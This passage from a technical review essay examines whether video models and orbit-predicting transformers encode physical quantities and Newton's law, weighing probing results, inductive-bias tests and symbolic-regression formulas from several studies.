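All five rows concern how a network stores the state. A network could spread direction over 50 dimensions and still compute the correct next position from it, or store direction neatly in two dimensions and apply the wrong rule. The results are therefore evidence against a tidy format like a physics engine's, but they don't show which law, if any, the network uses to get from one moment to the next.

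### Whole frames and single objects

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 are encoders, which turn a video into hidden states. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three video generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They rendered 200 clips of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, balls colliding elastically, and a ball thrown under weak gravity. They compressed each clip, mixed it with noise and passed it through the generator once, then fitted ridge probes to the hidden states.

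The whole-frame readout averages all the hidden states. The object readout averages only those in a disk around the object, about 1–2% of the total, and uses the simulator's record to locate the object. The table gives R² at equal strengths of signal and noise, averaged over ten layers.

| Quantity and readout | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, whole frame | 0.78 (+0.53) | 0.74 (+0.56) | 0.64 (+0.49) |
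| Speed, object | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Momentum, whole frame | 0.91 (+0.15) | 0.92 (+0.19) | 0.83 (+0.14) |
| Momentum, object | 0.93 (+0.45) | 0.90 (+0.40) | 0.85 (+0.33) |
| Mass, whole frame | 0.96 (+0.03) | 0.93 (+0.21) | 0.96 (+0.16) |
| Mass, object | 0.96 (+0.68) | 0.90 (+0.54) | 0.94 (+0.37) |
| Gravity, whole frame | 0.13 (+0.07) | 0.23 (+0.30) | 0.17 (+0.16) |
| Gravity, object | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |

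The number in brackets is the gain over a probe on the generator's input, the noisy compressed video plus a clean first frame. Kneifl and colleagues averaged this input over the same region as the hidden states, so each readout has its own baseline. For speed in Wan, the whole-frame baseline is 0.78 − 0.53 = 0.25 and the object baseline is 0.98 − 0.14 = 0.84. Most of the 0.98 was therefore already available from the input. The input contains some motion because the compression merges four video frames into one.

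The bracketed figures can mislead in the other direction too. Mass in Wan scores 0.96 with either readout, but the gain is 0.03 for the whole frame and 0.68 for the object. Both readouts use the same hidden states, so the generator can hardly have computed more in one case than in the other. The gains differ because the baseline is lower for the object, probably because the disk grows with the ball. A large ball fills more of the frame than a small one, but every ball fills the same share of its own disk, so averaging over the disk removes the simplest clue to size.

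The mass probe can also predict mass from size alone, because Kneifl and colleagues gave every ball the same density. Its score therefore measures how well the hidden state encodes the ball's radius.

The probe scores for momentum and kinetic energy are about what one would expect from hidden states that contain only size and speed, so they don't show that the generator multiplies mass by speed to get momentum. Kneifl and colleagues drew the rolling balls from ranges in which the radius varies by a factor of two, so mass varies by a factor of eight, and speed varies by a factor of four. For independent uniform draws from those ranges, the best weighted sum of mass and speed, without multiplying them, predicts momentum with an R² of 0.92, compared with the probe score of 0.93. It predicts kinetic energy with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.89 for the object probe on Wan.

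Gravity can't be determined from a single frame. Even in the clean compressed video, a probe on one time slot reached only 0.07–0.12, while a probe on one slot of the generator's hidden states reached 0.41–0.81. The generator must have combined information from several moments and stored the result near the ball. Kneifl and colleagues say that the generators "add information beyond their input", though strictly they only make information already in the input easier to read.

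A weakness of the object readout is that its disk follows the ball's true path. If the hidden states contain any trace of their location in the frame, the choice of which ones to average already reveals some of the motion. Kneifl and colleagues tested this with a decoy disk that mirrored the ball's movements on the other side of the frame. A probe on the decoy recovered some information about direction, though much less than a probe on the ball. When they kept the decoy still, the decoy probe's scores fell sharply. The whole-frame scores are therefore the more cautious estimate for speed and direction.

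The probes partly transferred to new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the ball with a can, changed the floor, moved the camera, or added more balls. Without adjustment, 26 of 57 object-probe scores were negative. The predictions still correlated with the true values (median 0.896), but their scale and offset were wrong. After they corrected the scale and offset using ten clips from the new scene, the median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX, but only 0.295 for Open-Sora. A fixed direction in the hidden state can therefore track speed in several scenes, even though the scale and offset needed to convert it to speed differ between scenes.

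They also changed the generated videos by pushing the hidden states towards "right" during the first quarter of the denoising steps, using 52 random seeds for which each generator had produced a ball rolling left. This reversed the ball in 45% of Wan's videos, 35% of CogVideoX's and 31% of Open-Sora's. Asking in the text prompt for a ball that rolls right worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4%, respectively. Pushing towards "left" never produced a ball rolling right, but only 33–77% of the videos still showed a ball clearly rolling left, so the push damages some videos. The successful reversals are good evidence that the generators use the direction of motion they encode. They aren't evidence about the law of motion, which is the same for a ball rolling left or right.

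### Is velocity in Wan or not?

Jain and Wu probed Wan 2.2, a later and smaller version of Wan, and got a different result. From the first block of the network, linear probes recovered an object's position and whether it was touching something. They recovered velocity, orientation and rate of rotation only weakly at every depth. Nonlinear probes occasionally found traces of velocity and acceleration, but not consistently across layers and noise levels.

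Jain and Wu note the contrast with Joseph and colleagues and point out that the experiments use different units of analysis. The differences in the test videos may matter even more.

| | Joseph and colleagues | Kneifl and colleagues | Jain and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | One ball in a straight line | Rolling, colliding or thrown balls | Everyday objects that fall, bounce, roll and collide |
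| Velocity within a clip | Constant or steadily rising | Constant, slowly changing, or with a jump at impact | Rapid changes |
| Camera | Same in every clip | Same within each scene type | Angle varies between clips |
| What one hidden vector covers | The whole clip | One object, over the clip or in one time slot | One object in one time slot |
| Velocity or speed | Decodable | Speed R² of 0.94–0.98 for Wan and CogVideoX (object readout) | Weak |

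Averaging over a whole clip makes velocity easier to read for a ball with constant velocity. It can't be the full explanation, because Kneifl and colleagues also probed the speed in each time slot separately and, for Wan, got 0.95 in the collisions and 0.97 for the thrown ball.

The pace of the motion is a more likely explanation. Jain and Wu drop objects from 0.5 to 0.7 metres, which takes 0.32 to 0.38 seconds at Earth's gravity. Each of Wan's time slots covers four frames, or a sixth of a second, so the fall lasts about two slots out of 13, and the object's speed changes by about 1.6 metres per second within each slot. In the thrown-ball clips, gravity is at most 0.26 m/s², so the velocity changes by less than 0.05 metres per second within a slot. A single velocity therefore describes a slot well in the thrown-ball clips but not in the clips of objects falling at Earth's gravity.

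Changes in camera angle could also contribute. The simulator behind Jain and Wu's benchmark records motion along fixed axes in the room, but the camera angle changes from clip to clip. If the probe's targets use those axes, the same movement across the screen corresponds to different velocities in different clips. Kneifl and colleagues found that changing the viewpoint disrupted their probes more than the other scene changes did, even though probes fitted separately to the new viewpoint worked well.

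This explanation is a guess, because neither study isolates any of these factors and the two Wan models also differ. Settling it would require running both versions of Wan on the same clips.

The disagreement matters less for physics than it might seem, because an attention layer could still compute velocity by comparing the positions in two slots. Poor probe accuracy on one slot shows that Wan 2.2 doesn't store velocity explicitly alongside position there, but the network could still have the information.

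Jain and Wu also tested whether Wan 2.2 uses the position that they decoded. At each layer and noise level, they found the directions B from which position could be read, and removed that part of the hidden state h:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

They then measured how much worse the network became at denoising, its training task, without the position directions. Removing anything might do harm, so they ran two controls. One removed the same number of random directions, and the other removed about as much of the variation in the hidden states as the position directions held. Removing the position directions raised the error far more than either control.

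This is convincing evidence that Wan 2.2 relies on those directions to remove noise. That is unsurprising, since a network can't restore a blurred ball without information about its position. A denoiser that hadn't learned how things fall would need the position just as much.

Training on 5,000 simulated clips made position and contact easier to decode and reduced the error in generated trajectories by about a fifth. Jain and Wu did not test whether the first change caused the second.

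### Stronger probes and impossible events

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a video model, using the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families and the generator LTX-Video. Its probes classified clips as physically plausible or implausible and did not test for position or velocity.

One of the two benchmarks, Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), contains pairs of very similar videos, one plausible and one not. A probe gets credit for a pair only if it judges both videos correctly. The table gives the average share of correct pairs at the best layer for each probe.

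| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Temporal attentive probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
| LTX-Video | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

The linear probe and the small neural network both receive a single average of the hidden states, so V-JEPA's gain from 47.5% to 87.7% comes entirely from combining the same numbers nonlinearly. The temporal attentive probe receives all the hidden states separately and has its own attention layers, so it can compare different places and moments. Its further gain could come from the extra information, the extra computation, or both.

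The probe, rather than the video model, may be supplying the rule that balls don't vanish. The model's hidden state might record only that a ball went behind a screen and that nothing was there when the screen dropped, and a capable probe could learn the rule from the labelled examples. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the probe's capacity makes it hard to attribute the gain to temporal modelling.

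The ranking of the models also depends on the probe. LTX-Video is the best of the six with a linear probe and the worst with the attentive one, so the choice of probe can change the conclusion about which kind of training teaches a model the most physics.

When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probe with labels shuffled within each pair, its score fell to between 9% and 17%. This is below the 25% expected from independent guesses, presumably because the probe tends to give the same answer for two nearly identical videos. The control makes it unlikely that the probe succeeds through a quirk of the data split, but the probe could still be learning the rule itself from correct labels. Testing that would require the same probe on an untrained encoder, which Punzo and colleagues do not report.

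Their tests with altered videos are more revealing. When they replaced each clip with one repeated frame, V-JEPA's score with the attentive probe fell from 95% to about 11%, so the probe needs more than one frame. When they put the frames in a random order, it still got 72% of the pairs right. On the other benchmark, IntPhys2, the attentive probe on V-JEPA 2.1 scored 60.8% whether or not the frames were shuffled, though that test set has only 51 scenes, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, a law of motion describes how one moment leads to the next, so a judgement that the probe still gets right with the frames in random order can't depend much on such a law.

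### Which of these videos contain a law?

A probe can provide evidence about a governing law only if the law relates the quantities in the videos. Several of the datasets do not meet this requirement.

In the constant-speed clips of Joseph and colleagues, no force or friction acts on the ball, so its velocity never changes. In the accelerating clips, the simulator pushes the ball with a force F = ma whose direction and strength vary from clip to clip. The force has no visible cause and doesn't depend on the ball's position or speed, so two balls at the same place with the same velocity can accelerate differently if they are in different clips. A network therefore can't learn a function from the visible state to the acceleration, as it could for a planet near a star. It can measure the acceleration from the ball's path once the ball has moved, and a perfect score would show that the encoder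 had done so.

The rolling balls of Kneifl and colleagues also keep a constant velocity. Their thrown balls do follow a simple law, in which the downward velocity grows at a constant rate g throughout the clip. Since g varies between clips, a model has to infer it from the path, and the object probes show that Wan and CogVideoX do this quite well. But a model could get g by fitting a parabola to the path, just as a Keplerian model can fit an ellipse without computing a force.

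The collisions offer the most physics. If two balls have masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, and n is a vector of length 1 along the line between their centres at impact, the first ball leaves a frictionless elastic collision with velocity

$$\mathbf{v}_1'=\mathbf{v}_1-\frac{2m_2}{m_1+m_2}\left[(\mathbf{v}_1-\mathbf{v}_2)\cdot\mathbf{n}\right]\mathbf{n}$$

The rule for collisions gives a definite answer for every combination of masses and velocities, and a network could get it wrong. Kneifl and colleagues probed for the speeds before and after impact, and found that hidden states from before the collision contained information about the speed after it. For Wan, probing these earlier states for the later speed scored 80% as high as probing states from the later frames.

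This result does not show that the generator predicted the outcome of the collision. Its attention covers the entire clip, so hidden states for the early frames can draw on the later frames, where the second speed is visible through the noise. To test for prediction, the experiment would have to hide everything after the impact. If the same balls were rendered with a false rule, such as one that ignored their masses, a probe would probably still read both speeds, because both would still be on the screen.

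The same limitation applies to Jain and Wu's probes. Their objects fall, bounce and collide according to the simulator's rules, so there are laws to learn, but the probes also receive hidden states from a noisy copy of the true video. When Wan 2.2 generated the motion from the first frame, its largest trajectory errors were in free fall, which has the simplest law of the five tasks. This is partly because the score compares each video with a single reference, so a fall that starts slightly late counts as an error from then on.

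Punzo and colleagues used pairs from several sources. Of the 4,943 pairs they took from MVP, 1,274 are about the path or final position of a ball, which could depend on a law of motion. They report a single score for all pairs, and more than half of the pairs come from a source where the only question is whether the video is physically plausible.

Kneifl and colleagues say that their probes read physical states, "not whether the law relating states holds". Testing the law requires comparing the decoded quantities with each other or with the model's own predictions, in a system where the right answer isn't already in the input. Planetary orbits suit this test because the force on a planet depends on its position and the model never receives the force.

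## What did a test for Newton's law find in an accurate orbit predictor?

Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict orbits almost perfectly, then tested whether it would rely on Newton's quantities when learning something new. Rather than probe its hidden states, they retrained copies of the network on small new tasks and studied their answers where the labels had been withheld. The copies did badly, and the forces they predicted did not follow an inverse-square law. This is good evidence that a network can predict orbits accurately without adapting easily to Newtonian tasks, but weaker evidence that the law is absent from the network, because some of the failures have simpler explanations.

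### The predictor

Each simulated system has one star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, whose masses range from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's. Each orbit's long axis is between 0.6 and 84 astronomical units (AU). The planets don't pull on one another, so each follows an exact ellipse. Vafa and colleagues found the planets' positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on a known ellipse at a given time, so the simulator produced Newtonian orbits without calculating a force at each step.

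The positions in one system form a sequence of 1,000 observations. Ten million of these sequences gave 20 billion *tokens*, the units a transformer processes. Each token is the bin of one coordinate. The transformer had 109 million parameters and trained for 25 passes through the data. Vafa and colleagues also tried training on continuous coordinates, but the bins worked better.

The R² on held-out orbits was above 0.9999. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts that start from position 500 in a sequence.

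| Forecast | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 7.53 × 10⁻² | 5.53 × 10⁻² | 1.39 × 10⁻¹ |
| Previous position | 1.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.04 × 10⁻² |
| Transformer | 1.90 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.56 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.74 × 10⁻⁵ |

(Another version of the paper has a table for a model trained only on six-month intervals, with errors of 1.04 × 10⁻⁷ at one step and 3.75 × 10⁻⁷ at 100.)

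The errors are a better guide to the transformer's accuracy than R², because repeating a planet's last position already gives an R² of about 0.998 relative to its average position. The transformer's one-step squared error is about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from repeating the last position.

Even so, for many of these planets the next position depends very little on the force. At 20 AU from a star like the Sun, gravity moves a planet about 0.025 AU away from a straight-line continuation over half a year, which is less than two bins. Over a week, it moves the planet about a four-hundredth of a bin. A network can't detect an effect this small from three successive positions, so it has to combine observations over a long stretch of the orbit.

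### How the inductive bias probe works

Two learning algorithms may fit the same hundred labelled examples equally well and still disagree on other inputs, because the examples don't determine the answers there. An algorithm's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some kinds of function rather than others. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network which has learned Newtonian mechanics should be biased towards functions of the Newtonian state, which they define to include the masses. On any new task that depends smoothly on the state, the network should then give nearly the same answer for two moments with nearly the same state.

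To test this, they created 100 prediction tasks. For each task, they drew 100 orbit sequences and described the state at every moment by six numbers. They drew 50 random sets of six weights and kept the set whose weighted sum of these numbers best preserved the distances between states. They labelled one random moment from each sequence with this sum, the quantity to predict, which gave 100 examples per task.

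They *fine-tuned* the predictor on each task separately, continuing its training from the pretrained weights with the new labels. This produced 100 networks, which all made predictions for the same held-out inputs.

The next step compares pairs of inputs. If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x by the network fine-tuned on task D, the *extrapolative predictability* of two inputs is

$$\hat{I}(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{1}{100}\sum_{D}\left(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j)\right)^2$$

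This measure is zero if each of the 100 networks gives the same answer for both inputs, and it becomes more negative as the two answers diverge. The general definition also allows a function that converts one answer into the other, but the orbit experiment doesn't use it. The measure shows only which inputs the networks treat alike, not whether their predictions are correct.

For comparison, an *oracle* learns the same tasks from the six true state numbers instead of the recorded positions. Vafa and colleagues tried a linear oracle and a small neural network, with similar results. They sorted pairs of inputs into 20 groups by how much the oracle's outputs for the two inputs differed, then averaged the transformer's results within each group.

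The plot has the oracle's value on the horizontal axis and the transformer's on the vertical axis. Suppose the oracle's answers differ by 0.1 on every task for two similar states and by 2 for two very different states. The oracle's predictabilities are then −0.01 and −4. A transformer that extrapolates the same way gets about the same values, so its points lie near the 45-degree line. If the transformer's answers differ by 1 for both pairs, it gets −1 each time and the points form a flat line, because its answers don't reflect how similar the states are.

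The orbit predictor's points were far from the 45-degree line. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

The method can produce good scores. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on sequences of moves along a short line, where the state is the current position. When the line had two or three positions, the networks' inductive bias matched the true state well. The match got worse as they added positions, up to five, and the transformer did worse than the recurrent and state-space networks.

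### Why they did not use an ordinary probe

Ordinary probes can give different results for two equivalent descriptions of the same state. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work on Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Probes of a network trained on lists of moves gave different results depending on whether the researchers labelled discs by colour or relative to the player whose turn it was. Vafa and colleagues' method avoids this problem in games because it only tests whether two lists of moves lead to the same board.

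They also wanted to measure how well these networks adapt to new tasks, which matters to the people who use them. A *foundation model* is a large model trained on one general task so that others can adapt it to new ones, and what its hidden states contain may not predict how well it adapts. In a thread about the paper, Vafa (2025) remarked that Newton didn't add much if you only care about orbits. On this view, Newton's contribution was a starting point for new problems, such as pendulums and cannonballs.

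The advantage over ordinary probes is smaller for orbits than for board games. Two continuous states are almost never exactly equal, so the orbit version measures distances instead of checking for equality, and its tasks are to predict weighted sums of one particular set of coordinates. If GM is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. A Keplerian model that stores the ellipse, place and direction therefore has the same information, but to predict a weighted sum of velocities it would have to learn a complicated conversion from only 100 examples. It could get a low score despite storing the full state in another form.

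A low score can also come from poor adaptation. Suppose fine-tuning shrinks the differences between the oracle's answers by a factor c and adds an independent random error with variance σ² to each answer. The expected predictability is then

$$\hat{I}=c^2 I^{*}-2\sigma^2$$

where I* is the oracle's value. With c = 0.3 and σ = 0.7, the two pairs in the example above get −0.98 and −1.34 instead of −0.01 and −4. The plot would be nearly flat even though the predictions still depend on the Newtonian state. An untrained transformer that went through the same fine-tuning would be a useful comparison here, because it would show how much of the flatness comes from learning with so few examples.

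### Forces in our solar system

The force tests are easier to interpret, because they have right answers. In one, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the predictor on the orbits of the solar system's eight planets and gave it the true force vector for 1% of the observations, or about ten per planet if each sequence has the usual 1,000. They trained for 10,000 steps, tried several learning rates and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data.

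The predicted force vectors were poor. An oracle did well by averaging the forces at the two labelled moments closest in state to the one being predicted, so about ten labels were enough for a method that could identify similar moments.

At first sight this test seems unfair, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which the orbit doesn't reveal. However, Vafa and colleagues divided the forces in each sequence by the largest one. This removes both masses:

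$$\frac{F}{F_{\max}}=\frac{Gm_1m_2/r^2}{Gm_1m_2/r_{\min}^2}=\left(\frac{r_{\min}}{r}\right)^2$$

Here r_min is the planet's smallest distance from the Sun. Earth's orbit is so close to a circle that its normalised force never falls below 0.93, so an arrow of length 1 that always points at the Sun would nearly match it.

The oracle's access to the true state was less of an unfair advantage here than it looks. Drawing the force arrow requires the planet's position relative to the Sun, and the transformer received the planet's position as input, rounded to the nearest bin. It did not have to infer a velocity or a mass.

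But this also means that the test is weak evidence about Newton's law in particular. A Keplerian model places the Sun at a focus of the ellipse, which is all the task requires. The transformer failed to turn a known position into a direction after seeing a few examples, which is easier than discovering gravity. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the bins, because a network must learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together in space.

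### Five samples and five formulas

For a larger test, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10,000 systems, each with one star and one planet. They fine-tuned the predictor on 9,000 of these systems to output the size of the force, and tested it on the other 1,000. This time they did not normalise the forces, because they wanted the predictions to depend on the masses.

They then used *symbolic regression* to look for a formula that described the network's predictions. This method searches through combinations of variables, constants and operations for a short expression that fits a set of numbers. They gave the program PySR the true planet mass m₁, star mass m₂ and distance r as variables, with the transformer's predicted force as the target. If the transformer had applied Newton's law, the search should have returned something proportional to m₁m₂/r².

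They did this for five random samples, each containing many planetary systems, and got a different formula every time. The oracle's predictions gave the correct law for all five. The right-hand column below is a calculation of how each formula behaves over the simulated ranges, with masses in units of the Sun's mass.

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force (up to a constant factor) | Behaviour |
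|---|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) | Apart from the oscillating bracket, rises with distance and falls with the star's mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | Constant to five decimal places |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Jumps between 0.54 and 1 with tiny changes in the planet's mass |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Jumps between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Oscillates between 0.54 and 1 as the star's mass changes |

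Only two of the five formulas contain the distance. The true force varies by a factor of more than a billion over these ranges, but the formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 each vary by less than a factor of two.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, though the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions with the same weights. A more modest reading is that no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r describes the predictions well, so the search returns whatever happens to fit a given sample slightly better than a constant. The formulas for samples 3 and 4 look like examples of this. When m₁ is below 0.001, a sine of 1/m₁ oscillates so quickly that it can produce arbitrary numbers.

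The formulas are evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they are poor evidence of what the network does instead. For example, they don't establish that it calculates nested sines.

Ordinary prediction errors could also have produced these formulas. The force on a planet of 0.001 solar masses at 1 AU from its star is 40,000 times the force on a planet of 0.00001 solar masses at 20 AU from the same star. Fine-tuning with a squared-error loss on unnormalised forces would therefore mostly fit a few heavy planets close to their stars and hardly penalise mistakes on the rest. A network that had an inverse-square rule might still produce forces too messy for a formula search to recover the rule.

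The oracle partly answers this objection. Its success shows that the search can find Newton's law when the predictions are accurate enough, but not how large the errors can be before the search fails. One could test whether errors as large as the transformer's make it fail by adding errors of that size to the true forces and running PySR on the result. If the search still returned m₁m₂/r², ordinary error would not explain the strange formulas.

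### Can the network know the masses?

The planet's mass matters much more in this experiment than in the solar-system one. It accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the force over the simulated ranges, so even a perfect Newtonian model would predict the force with large errors if it were given only the orbits.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two force values from each test sequence during fine-tuning. One is enough in principle. If the force is F₀ at distance r₀, then at any other distance in the same system

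$$F(r)=F_0\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2$$

Under the inverse-square law, for example, a force of 8 at distance 1 means a force of 2 at distance 2, whatever the masses are. A model that used this law could set the scale from the first value and check it against the second.

The transformer doesn't get the revealed force values as input when it makes a prediction. They serve only as training labels, so fine-tuning has to store a separate constant in the weights for each of 1,000 test systems and link it to the right orbit. A network might represent how force varies with distance and still fail to store these constants or match them to their orbits. A cleaner test would put the revealed force values in the input sequence.

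Vafa and colleagues also ran a control in which the orbits do reveal both masses. They trained a new transformer on ten million systems of two bodies with comparable masses, each between 0.0001 and 0.01 solar masses, and recorded the positions relative to the common centre of mass. Both bodies now move visibly. If their distances from the centre are d₁ and d₂, and their relative orbit has period T and a long axis of length 2A, then

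$$\frac{m_1}{m_2}=\frac{d_2}{d_1},\qquad G(m_1+m_2)=\frac{4\pi^2A^3}{T^2}$$

A body that stays three times as far from the centre of mass as its partner has a third of its partner's mass. The second equation gives the total mass, and the ratio and total together determine both masses.

They made the inductive bias probe easier as well. Instead of testing the network on entirely new sequences, they gave it the answers at two random moments of each trajectory and tested it on the rest, so that it could pick up anything that stays constant along an orbit. The results were still poor, with points well away from the 45-degree line. Symbolic regression on the predicted forces gave

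$$F\propto m_1 e^{-r}$$

Vafa and colleagues call this formula and the others nonsensical. This one is wrong but less absurd than the earlier five, because its force grows with one of the masses and weakens with distance. It leaves out the other mass, and its force falls by a factor of about 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU, when it should fall by a factor of 4.

The control answers the objection that the masses are unidentifiable in principle, but the new systems make the force harder to detect in practice because such light bodies attract each other weakly. Two bodies of 0.005 solar masses each, 20 AU apart, take about 900 years to orbit each other. A sequence of 500 six-month steps covers over a quarter of that, which is plenty. If half the sequences used weekly steps, as in the main data, they would cover less than ten years, and each body's path would bend by less than half a bin over the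 whole record. A model could not infer the total mass or the force law from such a path, because it is practically a straight line.

So the control makes it unlikely that hidden masses are the whole explanation, at least for the sequences with long steps. A stronger control would keep the masses comparable but raise them to those of stars, which would shorten the orbital periods and leave no doubt that the positions contain the answer.

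### Does fine-tuning test what the network learned?

All these experiments change the network before testing it. Fine-tuning could overwrite a force calculation already inside the network, or fail to find it. *The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) makes this criticism. The paper proposes reading physical quantities from the network without fine-tuning it, and claims that this recovers the 1/r² dependence that the method of Vafa and colleagues misses.

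The formulas it prints don't support the claim. Its simplest one is

$$F\approx\frac{1}{1/r+1.16}$$

which gives 0.46 at distance 1, 0.60 at distance 2 and 0.79 at distance 10. The force grows with distance, when it should fall to a quarter between distances 1 and 2. The other formula, a sine of a sine of a sine, also grows over this range, and neither contains a mass. The comparison has another weakness, in that the formula listed for the fine-tuned network is identical, constants included, to the one Vafa and colleagues published for their first sample. It looks like a quotation of their result rather than a new run on the same data.

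This evidence for the criticism is poor, but the criticism could still be right. A successful readout without fine-tuning would also be hard to interpret, because a linear probe can compute acceleration from stored positions.

Vafa and colleagues would accept that they measured adaptation, because that was their aim. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that turns a dataset into a prediction function, and they describe their method as a way to avoid disputes about what fixed representations encode. They also claim less than some summaries of the paper suggest. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said they were asking whether such models had moved from predictions to world models ("have they done it so far?"), not whether they ever could.

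If the method measures adaptation, its scores should predict how well networks learn other new tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this in Othello with three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The correlations between inductive bias and performance were 0.44 to 0.76 in one version of the paper and 0.46 to 0.97 in another. However, pretraining lowered the transformer's inductive-bias scores but improved its accuracy on all three questions, so the link is imperfect.

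Results from Othello also suggest why an accurate predictor might ignore part of the state. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, so next-move prediction doesn't reward a network for telling them apart. The networks were more likely to confuse such boards. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often contained errors but still allowed the right moves.

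Similarly, a model can predict orbits well without representing the planet's mass. But this can't explain all the failures, because the predictor's fine-tuned copies also failed to separate states with the same position but different velocities. Planets in such states soon end up in different places, so the predictor has to distinguish them to forecast as well as it does. The information was probably available, but not in a form that the copies could learn to use from 100 examples.

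### Language models that already know the law

The orbit predictor was trained only on coordinates. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on three general-purpose language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text includes many statements of Newton's law. As Vafa described it in July 2025, they gave each model a few force magnitudes in the prompt, without explaining what the numbers were, and asked for the rest. None of the models could supply them.

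Putting the examples in the input avoids the worry about fine-tuning, because the weights stay fixed. But the models had to identify an unlabelled list of numbers as gravitational forces before they could apply the law. A physics student might fail at that step too, yet solve the problem once told that it involved gravity. Repeating the test with the numbers labelled as forces could separate the two abilities. If the models succeeded only with the labels, that would mean they can apply the law but don't identify when it is relevant.

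The result describes three systems from mid-2025. Their developers have also released much more capable models since then, and someone would have to rerun the test to find out whether those do better.

### A different law, or none?

To use the inductive bias probe, a researcher has to specify a candidate state in advance, and a low score shows only that the network doesn't extrapolate according to that state. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a limitation when the goal is to find out what representation a network does use. For orbits, they argue that the network relies on piecemeal heuristics, and their main evidence is the five inconsistent formulas.

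In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Liu argues that the network is a Keplerian model. He accepts that it isn't Newtonian but says this doesn't mean it lacks a world model, because several models of the world can predict the same observations equally well. People catch balls, for example, without solving Newton's equations.

The force experiments can't distinguish the heuristics account from the ellipse account, because both predict failure on a task that requires the planet's mass. The solar-system test fits the ellipse account less well, since a network that can use the ellipse should be able to find the direction to its focus. Fine-tuning the predictor to output the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation would be a more direct test. If the predictor learned these from a few examples but still failed on forces, that would support Liu's ellipse account. If it failed on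 both, the problem would lie in how the network adapts.

Vafa and colleagues examined what the network produced after retraining. Finding out whether its original hidden states contain the force requires a probe, so their experiments are not enough to support Liu's summary that the network's internal representations do not explicitly encode gravitational forces.

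## Does force become decodable when the model is trained differently?

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simulated orbits and probed them directly for force. The result depended on how many past positions each network could use. A linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly from a network limited to the last two positions. With 100 positions, the probe did worse on force but recovered the shape of the orbit almost perfectly, and the network predicted better.

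### Bins without a map

Liu and colleagues first examined the orbit predictor that Vafa and colleagues had released. In that network, each of the 7,000 coordinate bins has its own *embedding*, a vector that the network looks up when the bin occurs. The embeddings start out random, so bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The training loss, *cross-entropy*, depends only on the probability assigned to the correct bin, so a guess one bin away is penalised as much as a guess on the far side of the grid. The network can learn that two bins are neighbours only indirectly, from the similar circumstances in which planets pass through them. Liu and colleagues describe this as a lack of *spatial smoothness*, the property that nearby places have similar representations.

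*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) similarly argues that, for scientific models in general, cross-entropy on discrete tokens does not reward a network for preserving the geometry of its data. It acknowledges that other factors can distort the geometry too.

A linear probe from the released embeddings to the coordinates reached an R² of about 0.86. If every bin is weighted equally, the typical error is about 11 AU on a grid 100 AU wide, or roughly twice the distance from the Sun to Jupiter. The network's forecasts are far more accurate. Either its later layers compensate for inaccurate positions in the embeddings, or the embeddings store position in a nonlinear form that a linear probe can't read accurately.

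To find out what a good map requires, Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset, a sine wave in one dimension, and varied the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The share of the variance that the probe missed was roughly

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the data cuts the unexplained share of the variance (1 − R²) by a little more than half, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by 2.5. A network needs about 8,500 tokens to reach an R² of 0.99 with 128 bins, and about 870,000 with 7,000 bins. Finer bins record each position more precisely, but the network needs more examples to learn how the bins relate to each other.

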